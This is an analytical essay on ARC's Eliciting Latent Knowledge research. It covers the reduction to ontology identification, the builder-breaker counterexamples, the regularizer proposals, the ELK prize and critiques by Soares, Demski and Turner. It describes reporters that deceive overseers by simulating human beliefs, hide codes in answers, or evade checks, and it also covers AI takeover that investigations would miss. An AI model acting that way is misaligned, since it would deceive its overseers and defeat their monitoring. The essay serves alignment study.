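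They have a stronger argument that ELK will be hard to avoid. They imagine AI systems building a factory in Tanzania that is too complicated for anyone to understand, and ask whether people would accept not knowing if the factory was making drones to kill them. They had met nobody who would. Optimists expected either that ELK would be easy or that weaker AI systems, which people can still supervise, would help solve alignment first.

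This is a good reason to work on ELK, but it doesn't establish the reduction. It suggests that safe AI would need a solution to ELK, while the reduction requires the converse, that a solution to ELK would give people safe AI.

### What the reduction sets aside

ELK is certainly narrower than alignment. Christiano and colleagues list seven things that other theorists work on and that they were not doing:

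- dealing with how complex or incoherent human values are
- worrying about the incentives of powerful optimisers
- clarifying "agency" or "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it)
- looking for milder forms of optimisation, or studying how a measure stops being useful when an AI pushes it too hard
- designing an AI that reasons well about philosophy
- specifying counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) or a suitable theory of rational decisions
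- defining "honesty", or what it means to understand what a model is doing

They expected some of these problems to come back during work on ELK, as counterfactuals already had in their treatment of manipulation. They waited because they thought a problem is much easier to solve, or even to state, once a concrete situation requires the solution.

Nate Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), thinks ELK assumes away the hard part. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't keep up. He compares the reporter to a brain scanner that someone has improved throughout the evolution of mammals. The scanner might decode what an animal sees and still be useless once the animal starts reasoning about abstract mathematics. If the reporter did keep up with the AI, developers would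 have to keep a second very capable system honest. Soares wrote this as a conversation with an imaginary defender of ELK and warned that he might be misrepresenting the proposal.

Most of this is an argument that ELK is hard, which Christiano and colleagues would accept. A reporter that failed after a sudden jump in ability would not be a worst-case solution, so its failure would not count against the reduction. Soares's stronger point is that an AI may gain abilities outside training, as people gained most of theirs from culture rather than from their genes. The 2021 plan does leave part of this problem to future people and their AI systems, who would have to align any completely new kind of AI that an AI designed.

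### Whether the value question has only moved

Philosophers often divide alignment into the technical problem of making AI systems act on a chosen set of values and the normative problem of choosing those values. Dale and Saad observe in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that the normative problem has received relatively little attention. ELK is almost entirely a technical problem.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* accused researchers of pushing the normative question into an abstraction, such as a reward function, and hoping that this would solve most of the alignment problem. The commenter's example is a manager who wants to know whether an employee acted as intended. The answer depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, the effects on other people and whether circumstances had changed. The commenter doubts that "what the manager wanted" can be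 defined in general, and thinks that facts about an AI model's internals can't settle such questions either. The comment was about ARC's newer work on explaining neural networks, but it applies equally well to step 3, which depends heavily on what "safe" and "a person I would trust" mean.

Narrow elicitation is a partial answer. A manager can recognize that an employee has imprisoned them without having a general theory of good work. The commenter accepts something close to this, and agrees that a detailed account of how a model works could show whether it hid information or took an irreversible step without permission. But they disagree with ARC about how much of alignment such checks cover.

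Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano similarly suggested asking how likely an incident would be to look horribly wrong if people investigated it. He thinks reliable answers would provide most of what people want, but the question doesn't help if an AI takes over in a way that an investigation would miss. People would then need to ask about the diamond itself rather than what they would observe. He has some ideas about how to do this, but calls them "far from a complete story".

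In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls "Aligned to What?" the most neglected part of the agenda. He still favours a version of the 2021 proposal, in which an AI keeps its user safe, helps them learn and leaves the hard questions to their future self. One technical difficulty is rewarding the AI for making the world better without also rewarding it for persuading the user that the world is better. Christiano and colleagues sketched a solution in 2021, in which people from one possible future judge a different one, so that an AI gains nothing by making the people in a future easy to please. They hoped to return to the whole topic in later articles, but Winer writes that ARC has recently spent very little time on it.

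Building the tool first is reasonable if the same tool would work for whatever people later decide they want. Winer suspects that it would, but says nobody has done the work to find out and that ARC won't be able to test it for years. ARC can't postpone the question indefinitely, because by his account its plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or states of the world. He thinks useful work on the question requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the rest of alignment. Few people have both, and he hopes to learn enough to start soon.

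## Reducing eliciting latent knowledge to ontology identification

ARC next narrowed eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to ontology identification, the task of matching a model's unfamiliar concepts to human ones. It reached this narrower problem by trying to improve the reporter's training data. Observers had supplied all the answers in that data, so the reporter could score perfectly by simulating an observer. If developers had correct answers for cases that fool an observer, training would penalise this human simulator and favour the direct translator, which answers honestly.

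"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes three rounds of the builder-breaker game in which the builder finds somebody better informed to label the data, and the breaker responds each time by describing a reporter that imitates that person.

### A human operator labels the data

The builder first asks a trusted person to operate the SmartVault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage. The operator knows what they were trying to do, so they know more than the watchers.

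Suppose a person looking for software vulnerabilities in the camera could think of a hundred. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those, finds nothing wrong and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator labels the camera as tampered with, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong.

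The breaker replies with a more diligent human simulator. The operator found vulnerability 9 using ideas that the observer also has, and could have explained the plan afterwards. A reporter could therefore simulate an observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities.

Doing this perfectly would sometimes take far too long. If the operator encrypts a message, an observer with the same knowledge might need an exponential number of steps to decrypt it. But the reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal after the attack, its computation must take vulnerability 9 into account, and a reporter that searches as hard as it can should find it too. If the predictor misses the attack, the direct translator also answers incorrectly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this argument skips some subtleties, but no training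 case appears to separate the two reporters.

The direct translator and the diligent human simulator give different answers once a more capable AI runs the vault. The AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows, under conditions that look harmless to people. Checking every vulnerability a person could think of would not reveal this attack. The direct translator would report the tampering, while the diligent human simulator would report that all is well.

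A reporter trained to predict the operator's labels might not do better, even though operators always know about their own attacks. A human operator who triggered this fault would probably have done so by accident, and would be as surprised as anyone watching. The reporter could also infer, more accurately but less usefully, that somebody has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

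### AI assistants help people do science

The diligent human simulator fails because it lacks some fact that humans don't know, so the builder tries to teach people more facts. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to understand the world better, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could do much of this work quickly. With their help, an operator could plan attacks that no unassisted person would understand, and a reporter limited to the original human concepts would mislabel those attacks.

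The assistants might themselves be dangerous. Researchers had proposed training them through debate between AI systems, or through amplification, in which people split a task into pieces small enough to check, but nobody had shown that either method works. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless assume that the assistants do science well and describe the results as honestly as they can. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to these proposals, and thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if the proposals succeeded.

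This time the breaker answers that gradient descent and science may need different amounts of effort to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, makes whatever small changes improve the predictions, whether or not anyone can understand them, whereas scientists mostly make changes they understand. There is no obvious reason why the effort would be equal, and the difference in effort between predicting how a protein folds and explaining it suggests that it might not be.

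If teaching people everything the predictor has learned takes far more resources than training the unsafe system, the assistants must stop early to stay within ARC's limit. A reporter can then simulate the best-educated person possible under that limit. It matches every label such a person could produce, but misses any attack that depends on what the assistants had no time to teach.

This counterexample is weaker than the one about the operator, because the breaker never shows that science is slower. Christiano and colleagues accept that the builder might defeat it by finding an argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. For now, the breaker wins because the rules put the burden of proof on the builder. Whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some particular fact, the breaker can answer "no", and nobody knows how the builder would catch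 the breaker in a contradiction.

### People adopt the best available model

If gradient descent is better than science at finding good models, people could use it to improve their own. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which appeared in the plan for Cakey as a search for baking instructions. Here the search is over changes to the human Bayes net. It has three parts:

1. Consider a possible change *z* to the human Bayes net.
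2. Train a network to imitate the predictions that a person, helped by AI assistants, would make after adopting *z*.
3. Search for the change that gives the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

One way to write the score of a change is

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*).

*P*(*z*) is the probability people assign to the change before seeing the data. The sum measures how well they predict each outcome *yᵢ* from the situation *xᵢ* after adopting the change. A strange change can still score highest if it improves the predictions enough.

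Christiano and colleagues call this approach even more speculative than debate and amplification, and again assume that it works. The operator now has the best model the computing budget can find, which may be much better than the best one scientists could build with the same budget. A reporter that simulates a well-educated scientist would fail to reproduce some of the operator's labels.

The breaker's final counterexample is ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. The builder hopes the search will add detail, such as the behaviour of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the best model might have no variable for diamonds or robbers. It might also keep a variable called "diamond" but change what it stands for, which is worse if nobody notices.

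An operator who adopted such a model could predict the footage extremely well and still have no idea whether the diamond was in the room. They could label the footage itself, but the developers already had that.

### What the three rounds concede

Christiano and colleagues grant the builder nearly everything a supporter of each method could ask for, then look for a difficulty that remains.

| Who labels the data | What they grant | What still goes wrong |
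|---|---|---|
| A human operator | Operators label their own attacks without mistakes | A stronger AI uses facts that no person knows |
| A person with AI assistants | Debate or amplification produces honest assistants who are good at science | The assistants can't teach everything within the budget |
| A person using imitative generalization | The search finds the best model the budget allows | The person can't connect that model to diamonds and robbers |

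This makes the argument hard to dismiss on the grounds that debate will work well. Even someone who expects debate to produce excellent assistants still has to explain what those assistants would do with a model that contains no diamonds.

Assuming that there are no labelling mistakes looks like the most generous concession, since mistakes favour a human simulator, which copies them, over a direct translator, which doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment theorist, had treated the problem as central, because the best predictor of a label is a model of the person who gives it. Christiano and colleagues think developers could reduce mistakes by penalising only answers that are clearly worse than some alternative, having an AI critic warn people when they might be wrong, or rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter most. If training an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples,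 an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably be low enough. Even with perfect labels, the builder would still have failed in all three rounds.

The argument gives a good reason to study ontology identification, which would remain after other people had solved their problems. But solving it wouldn't necessarily make those other problems disappear. For example, a solution that relied on amplified people to label data would still need somebody to make amplification work.

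### The matching problem

Christiano and colleagues point out that understanding a finished model may be much easier than inventing it. People may therefore be able to understand the predictor's model despite an ontology mismatch, even though finding that model by doing science would take them too much computation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares ontology identification to a case where aliens simulate our universe and hand us the code, a computer to run it on, and the program that turns it into video. Working out the laws of physics unaided might have taken people tens of thousands of years. With the code running, they could look for the parts that correspond to their own bodies and houses, and might find them in a few years. The right match could be obvious once somebody found it.

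A worst-case solution needs more than the possibility that the right match could be obvious. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* asks for a description of how people would recognise the right match in any Bayes net, or any other kind of model, that the breaker chooses. Nobody would have time to carry out the whole procedure, but the description should convince readers that a team could do so eventually. Developers could then use the procedure to define what they train the reporter to do.

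Ontology identification is the problem of finding this match. Under the 2021 report's definition, the learned model must take the simple form of inference in a probabilistic model, and that model must correspond in some way to the human one, so that the main difficulty is working out how the two correspond. "Inference" is meant broadly here and includes deducing conclusions from premises in formal logic.

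Let the predictor's variables be *v*₁, …, *vₙ* and the human's be *h*₁, …, *hₘ*. The task is to find, for each *hⱼ*, a function *fⱼ* such that *fⱼ*(*v*₁, …, *vₙ*) gives the correct value of *hⱼ*. But "correct" has no precise definition yet. Christiano and colleagues think of each function as combining two matches, one between the predictor's variables and reality and one between reality and the human's variables. They can't say in general what these matches are, or even why they should exist.

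### Where the diamond is

The SmartVault example shows how the function can get harder to find. The predictor again has one variable for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), and the human has a single variable for the diamond's location.

If the predictor's variables have values such as "diamond", "glass" and "air", the function is a short search for the diamond. It also has to find the robber's pack, since the pack moves. If the predictor gives a 30% probability to the diamond being in the vault and 70% to its being in the pack, the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is 30%.

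If a robber takes the diamond and leaves a glass copy behind, the variables for the vault represent glass, so the function reports that the diamond is in the pack. A human simulator uses only the variables for the footage. The footage shows something sparkling on the pedestal, so the simulator reports that the diamond is in the vault.

The next version of the predictor records which atom is at each position, and no variable has the value "diamond". The function has to look for a clump of carbon atoms that each bond to four neighbours, and tell it apart from the other diamonds in the world. People with a chemistry textbook could still write this function.

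In the worst version, the predictor has no variables for positions or atoms. Each variable stands for a regularity that helps predict footage, and information about the diamond is spread over many of them. A correct function may still exist, but nobody knows what to look for. Testing candidates on easy cases doesn't help, because the human simulator passes those tests too.

Christiano and colleagues also give a fully specified example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die each turn depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor works with individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain what they see with a short list of objects. One of these, "D", has size 5 and moves diagonally.

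A D is five cells in a particular arrangement. When somebody asks whether there is a D at some place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities the predictor assigns to histories of the grid in which that arrangement appears there. The human simulator turns each history into block totals and works out what a person would infer from them. If some other arrangement produced the same totals, the human simulator would report a D that wasn't there.

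The people have never seen a cell, yet the predictor's variables determine the correct answers to questions about D. This is useful to ARC because a sceptic could otherwise say that the idea of a correct translation between very different models is meaningless. It doesn't show that a correct translation exists for a messy network.

### How strange a real mismatch might be

The tidy examples of mismatched ontologies all come from physics, where one model has rigid bodies and the other has atoms, or one has particles and the other has strings. Christiano and colleagues find these examples useful to think with but don't expect to see them in practice. Scientists would be unusually good at discovering this kind of model for themselves, and a suitable training method would probably find the translation fairly easily.

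A mismatch can also occur in the other direction. An AI might make long-term forecasts using alien principles of sociology that describe how ideas spread without referring to what any individual believes or wants. These principles could still be translated into statements about individuals. But the AI would also be good at predicting what people say, which makes a human simulator easy to find.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses its concern on models whose contents people wouldn't recognise as concepts at any level. Its example is a large language model, in which researchers could identify some structures and computations but could not identify many others. The report says such models may mostly use human concepts in a form nobody had yet worked out, or some of their computation may be alien and have no short explanation. It describes the first possibility as plausible but too uncertain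 to rely on.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Alignment theorists had discussed this problem for a decade. Peter de Blanc described it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which Christiano and colleagues call the first write-up they know of. An ontological crisis happens when an AI replaces the world model in which its developers defined its goals, and those goals no longer refer to anything in the new model. The name "ontology identification" comes from the same line of work, and Arbital, a website that explained alignment problems, had a page on it. Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with caring about the problem long before they did.

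De Blanc proposed matching the old model's states to the new model's so that matched states develop in the same way. In the worst case, this fails. Suppose that in state *X* a robber has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks like state *Y*, where the diamond is safe. Matching *X* to *Y* reproduces exactly what people expect to see next, so it gets the best possible score. Christiano and colleagues don't think this would surprise de Blanc, who never claimed to have a worst-case solution.

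The 2021 version of the problem is narrower. Older discussions often required a translation good enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states, where it becomes unclear what human concepts mean. Christiano and colleagues require correct answers only in clear cases, such as a tampered camera. They set aside the problem of extending human concepts to strange situations, which other researchers call model splintering. They also consider a single network trained by gradient descent, whereas the older work often imagined an AI whose concepts change as it learns. These restrictions let them say exactly which reporter a proposed training method would produce, which nobody could do for "an AI having an ontological crisis".

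### Learned optimization, the remainder

The definition covers only models with a simple form. Christiano and colleagues tentatively divide ELK into two difficulties, ontology identification and learned optimization. Learned optimization means that the trained network itself learns or plans, which may create new knowledge in a new form. They don't count ordinary reasoning as learned optimization, since they expect a series of logical deductions to behave much like inference in a Bayes net.

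For example, a predictor might first work out which objects a scene contains and then train a small model to simulate them quickly. Some facts about the diamond might exist only in that inner model, which is different for every scene. The reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem for each scene to report those facts. This needn't take too much compute, because the predictor is already solving a learning problem each time.

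The developers use ELK methods because they want the truth, but training rewards the reporter only for matching their labels, not for solving the inner problem honestly. The quickest way to match the labels may be to train an inner reporter to say what people would say. Christiano and colleagues call the result a "meta-human-simulator".

A network might also use an inner model to plan. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a network with something like pen and paper, which it uses to work towards a better prediction. If the network runs a learning algorithm on the paper, there are two places to look for hidden knowledge: the inner model and whatever the algorithm has learned. A realistic AI might contain a confusing mixture of many such places.

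They had three preliminary ideas.

| Idea | How it would work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative generalization | Training finds the inner learner and shows it to people, who apply ELK to it themselves; the reporter learns from their answers | Imitative generalization may not work |
| Ask for a certificate | The reporter has to supply evidence for each answer, such as that the fastest function that does well on the training questions also gives it | Nobody knows what a full certificate would contain |
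| Do nothing | A good ELK method might carry over to inner learners unchanged | A capable network may detect inputs that could not have come from training and behave differently on them |

The first idea uses imitative generalization, which the third round only assumed for the sake of argument. If ARC's answer to learned optimization depends on this method, researchers have to make it work.

### Fifty per cent or five

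Christiano and colleagues were "very uncertain" whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They say learned optimization might be straightforward once ontology identification is solved, or might contain most of the difficulty.

Solving ontology identification would not solve ELK on either estimate, and on the lower one nearly all of the work would remain. By computer science's strict standard for a reduction, ARC had only identified a special case of ELK and had some hope of extending a solution to the rest.

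"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses on ontology identification because it treats that problem as the base case, like the first step in a proof by induction. Researchers can study simple models without considering models that contain other models. The reverse is very hard, because they can't say what an inner learner should do until they know what the outer one should do.

Christiano had started from the more ominous possibility that gradient descent produces a competent agent with its own goals, and looked for ways to learn what the agent knows without creating the agent. He found that ontology identification was the most obvious obstacle. If the agent cares about something that is simple in its own model, such as its observations, people could have that whole model and still not know whether the agent's plans were dangerous.

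But they also wrote that they were "fairly skeptical" of research that assumes one of the two difficulties is solved to work on the other. They thought the two were more like types of counterexample than separate problems, and that important difficulties could fall under neither. Apart from one appendix, their own report is about ontology identification.

The best defence of setting learned optimization aside is that Christiano and colleagues postponed the problem without assuming that somebody had solved it. They also prefer methods that might carry over to inner learners unchanged to methods that clearly would not, which gives them a way to notice trouble. But postponing a problem for long enough has the same result as assuming it away. The practical consequences could also be serious. Asked what they would do if somebody handed them a powerful AI at short notice, they thought their methods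 might work for simple cases but would "almost certainly break down" for large models that implement learned optimization.

The sharp left turn that Nate Soares fears falls mostly within this remainder. An AI that picks up new ways of thinking after training is learning on its own, and a translation that fits its old concepts may not fit the new ones. If Soares is right about how AI will develop, the lower estimate looks more likely.

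### Whether alignment can be split at all

Some critics doubt that any such division will hold. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), alignment researcher Abram Demski applies ARC's game to this question. He lists several established subproblems of alignment, including inner alignment and ontological crises, and points out that no specific plan fits them all together, so someone who picks one can't be very confident that the work will ever contribute to a solution. He recommends playing the game with the whole alignment problem for a while before settling on a part of it.

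One commenter on the post went further and doubted that anyone had definitively broken alignment into even two separable problems in a way that lasted. Problems are separable in this sense if somebody can work on one while hardly thinking about the other. The wider economy depends on such divisions, but the commenter suspected that something about alignment makes them difficult.

Christiano and colleagues partly agree, writing in the 2021 report that their two difficulties can't be distinguished very precisely. But the base-case argument is only that the separation works in one direction. A builder can work on simple models now and ignore inner learners, and whoever takes on inner learners later will need the result. This defence fails if inner learners need a completely different method, which Christiano and colleagues could not rule out.

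ARC also meets Demski's demand for a plan better than most, because the four steps for Cakey describe what a solution to ELK would be used for. And dividing a problem can be useful even if the final solution isn't divided the same way. For example, Scott Garrabrant worked in stages towards logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He first found methods with one desirable property each, then methods with several, and finally one with all of them, which has no parts that correspond to the earlier problems.

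Dividing a problem may also make it harder. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued this about the split between inner and outer alignment. The usual strategy there is to write down very accurately what people want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises his view that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

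The simplest form of this complaint doesn't apply to ontology identification, which is a special case of worst-case ELK and so can't be harder than it. But worst-case ELK could easily be harder than getting honest answers from the AI systems people will actually build.

### The contorted corner

Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, made that objection under Demski's post. He thinks the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He cites hopes for worst-case robustness as an example.

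Over the three rounds, the breaker supposes first that assistants can't teach people enough, and then that the best model throws away human concepts. Nobody had observed either. By the end, the builder is looking for a method that handles both cases, and may have overlooked a simpler one that would have worked on any real network.

Turner's own example also involves a diamond. Developers take a network trained to predict and imitate human data, and reward it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. He conjectures that this network won't start out with a detailed model of its own training. If the first rewards strengthen its concept of a diamond, it may come to value diamonds, and later updates may never produce a desire to manipulate the reward. He admits that this could be wrong, but he would ask which training settings make it true. In his view, breakers often conclude instead that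 ordinary reinforcement learning won't work.

Demski replies that the builder is free to make this argument or test it. He treats the game as a search in which researchers return to an abandoned proposal if the alternatives start to look worse. Outside worst-case research, they should also ask how likely a counterexample is. If a plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, it fails about once in a thousand times, which may be too often when everyone's life depends on it. With billions of coins, the risk is small enough to ignore.

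Turner accepted that he had been criticising how people, including himself, play the game more than the game as Demski described it. He also agreed that most of his point was that experiments can settle some of these questions. That seems right for ontology mismatch, since researchers can investigate whether networks represent the world in human concepts. A finding either way would change how much the third counterexample matters in practice, but it would not change the result of the game, because the breaker only needs the mismatch to be possible.

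They still disagreed about how far such experiments can be trusted. Demski compared relying on them to guessing what lies over the next hill by looking only at this side. He also thought that a large enough network will contain, by chance, some part that already models the training process, so training has to actively push against it. Turner expected early training to build simple features, such as edge detectors for images, long before anything so elaborate. He added that Demski's argument would count against every possible way of scoring a network's outputs. Another commenter thought this might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard.

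Demski said he would change his mind and consider the problem of deceptive AI basically solved if somebody had a measure of simplicity that reliably ruled out networks that model their own training. As far as he knew, nobody had found one despite trying. He doubted that the length of the shortest program would work, because the shortest program that fits a lot of data about our universe may well be a model of our universe that includes the people who give the rewards.

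## Attempts to solve ontology identification

Better labels had not separated the direct translator, which reports what the predictor knows, from the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for differences in how the two reporters work. Reporters that give the same answers in training can still differ in size, in speed, or in which parts of the predictor they read. Developers can use such a difference by adding a regularizer, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

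total loss = errors on the training questions + penalty on how the reporter works

If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters make equally few errors and training favours the one with the smaller penalty. To win, the breaker has to describe a predictor for which the favoured reporter is bad.

### Penalties on size and speed

A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons about the world, while the translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The translator's advantage might be greater if developers train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

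The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same size because the human model hasn't changed, but the translator can grow without any obvious limit. If the question is how many people are in a room, the predictor might describe the room as rigid bodies. If it describes molecules instead, then atoms, then fields, the definition of a person gets longer each time. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, and that the translator can't keep growing forever because the physical world is only finitely complex. But they thought translation might already be very complex for the networks of 2021.

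A penalty on computation time seems to fail in the same way. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may have to look at many of them to answer almost any question. But the human simulator's computation time can grow too, because it has to work out, as well as it can, what a person should infer from the footage, and some inferences are extremely hard. The translator can avoid much of this work by reusing what the predictor has already computed.

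So the breaker has to suppose that the training questions never require hard inference. An encrypted message, for example, would defeat the human simulator, but it might also defeat the translator, and then it wouldn't distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample offered much more hope than the earlier ones. Somebody might still find a set of questions that take the simulator a lot of computation and the translator little, which Christiano and colleagues left for further research.

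### Penalties on what the reporter reads

The predictor works out its forecast of the footage last. The human simulator needs this forecast to determine what a person would see, while the translator can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips on camera. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator also needs the predicted footage to check whether it shows a clue.

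Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for the total computation used to produce the variables it reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo all the predictor's computation.

This fails if the predictor can determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. For example, a very competent robber might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the theft is still uncertain, but people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe. A reporter could save time by answering that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds either that this is true or that people will believe it. It would then read less of the predictor than an honest reporter would.

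Another penalty could be log *N*, where *N* is the number of predictors a reporter works well with. A translator is specific to one predictor. To find the diamond, the translator might check whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would give gibberish with a different predictor. The human simulator reads only the variables for the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores footage in the same way.

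But a human simulator can be made just as dependent on a particular predictor. It could check that it is paired with that predictor and output nonsense if it isn't. It would then work with exactly one predictor, so its penalty would be log 1 = 0, the lowest possible. The check needs little extra computation, though the reporter has to store a description of the predictor. That description can be short even if the predictor is enormous, as in a simulation of countless atoms that all obey the same few laws.

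### Comparing answers across situations

A person may notice a problem by comparing answers that each look fine on their own. For example, two plans may be almost identical, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter reports tampering only in the obvious case, it may be a human simulator.

Developers could penalise such inconsistencies across randomly chosen groups of situations. A dishonest reporter wouldn't know which of the exponentially many possible comparisons to prepare for. Answering honestly might then be the easiest way to stay consistent.

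The breaker responds with a reporter that tries to look consistent instead of just imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this reporter could always find some consistent false story, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough on their own to establish the truth. They also think the story could take little computation to find in some possible worlds, since the checks depend mainly on the human model and not on the predictor's size. But they call this argument "very far from watertight", and say there may well be a check that gives the translator a large speed advantage.

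These counterexamples describe different kinds of predictor, so a builder might hope that no single predictor could have all the awkward features at once. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* made this hope explicit in early 2022. It listed nine such features and required a new method either to work when all nine were present or to come with an argument that some were impossible or contradicted each other. For example, the predictor could be arbitrarily large and still have a shorter description than the human model. The Game of Life shows that this is possible, since a few simple rules govern a grid of any size.

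### What ARC expected in 2021

The breaker found a counterexample to every penalty, but Christiano and colleagues counted the work as progress because the original human simulator no longer defeated every method and the breaker had to invent more elaborate counterexamples. They expected that if they got stuck, it would be somewhere very different.

They had three leads. If a bad reporter has to do something like translation internally, developers might be able to extract the translator from it. Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors looked promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they thought was the typical case. They also hoped to distinguish the reasons the two reporters' answers are consistent, although this seemed likely to raise old philosophical problems.

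Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. He gave a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. All three researchers hoped to be closer, by the end of 2022, either to a solution or to understanding the difficulty. That hope is much easier to satisfy, because almost any informative failure could count as a better understanding.

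### The ELK prize

ARC then invited other people to play the builder. It offered $5,000 for any training method that survived all the known counterexamples, even if ARC could defeat it with a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC awarded $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

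The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, and in other versions of the robbery does it in half a second, then a quarter, until the movement fits between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers once the movement is too fast for the camera to record, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

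To penalise such jumps, developers need to know when two situations are similar. They could compare the predictor's internal states, but the breaker can suppose that the predictor describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the state but completely changes its meaning, so the honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

Several winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Direct translation might be easiest when the predictor is simple, and each later reporter would need only a small update. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model which becomes honest early in training will stay honest. The breaker replies that a predictor may start using a second, unrelated way to model the world. Even if the predictor hardly uses it at first, an honest reporter needs a new translation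 for it, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier than learning the translation.

ARC had a counterexample for each of the other main families too.

| Proposal | How a bad reporter could pass |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI guess the predictor's internal state | Hide a code in answers that people can't check |
| Let the reporter read fewer of the predictor's variables | Use the fact that predicting people's beliefs may take fewer variables than finding the truth |
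| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Use a summary of what a person would believe, which may be shorter than a summary of the truth |
| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check whether the other answers still make sense | Recognise the alteration as a signal and say what a person would expect to follow from it |

Many of these counterexamples depend on the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. If researchers found this to be false for real networks, several rejected proposals would become worth testing, though they still wouldn't be worst-case solutions.

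The contest is good evidence that ontology identification was easier to work on than alignment as a whole. People outside the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could propose specific training methods, and ARC could respond with specific ways those methods would fail. But the contest gives little reason to think that the problem was close to a solution. ARC said that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, and that the proposals converged more than it had expected. This could mean that there are few good ideas to find, or that everyone had started from the same report.

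Later in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about a problem it described as open and central to its approach to ELK. By the end of the year, ARC had changed its approach without solving ontology identification or proving it impossible. It is hard to judge whether the hope for significant progress was met, since ARC had collected many new counterexamples. Christiano's 25% forecast was for more than that. The new approach could count as a qualitative change in ARC's picture, but it changed what ARC was trying to solve and left the original problem open.

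### Would a guaranteed method prove too much?

One response to ARC's request for feedback tried to show that no automatic method could solve ontology identification with a guarantee. It considers yes-or-no questions and an "easy set" of situations in which people always answer correctly. The method receives a predictor and a finite number of labelled examples from the easy set, and has to produce a reporter that meets two conditions:

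- **Safety:** it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
- **Generalization:** it answers "yes" in at least one situation outside the easy set.

These look like modest demands, but together they allow the method to improve itself. A "yes" outside the easy set must be correct, so developers can add that situation to the easy set. They then train another predictor, run the method again and get at least one more situation. If *E*₀ is the original easy set and *C* contains every situation in which the question has an objective answer, the process gives

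*E*₀ ⊂ *E*₁ ⊂ *E*₂ ⊂ … ⊂ *C*

The process can continue until it reaches *C*, as long as developers can keep finding predictors whose computations contain the information they need. Developers could then use a few easy examples to answer every hard question.

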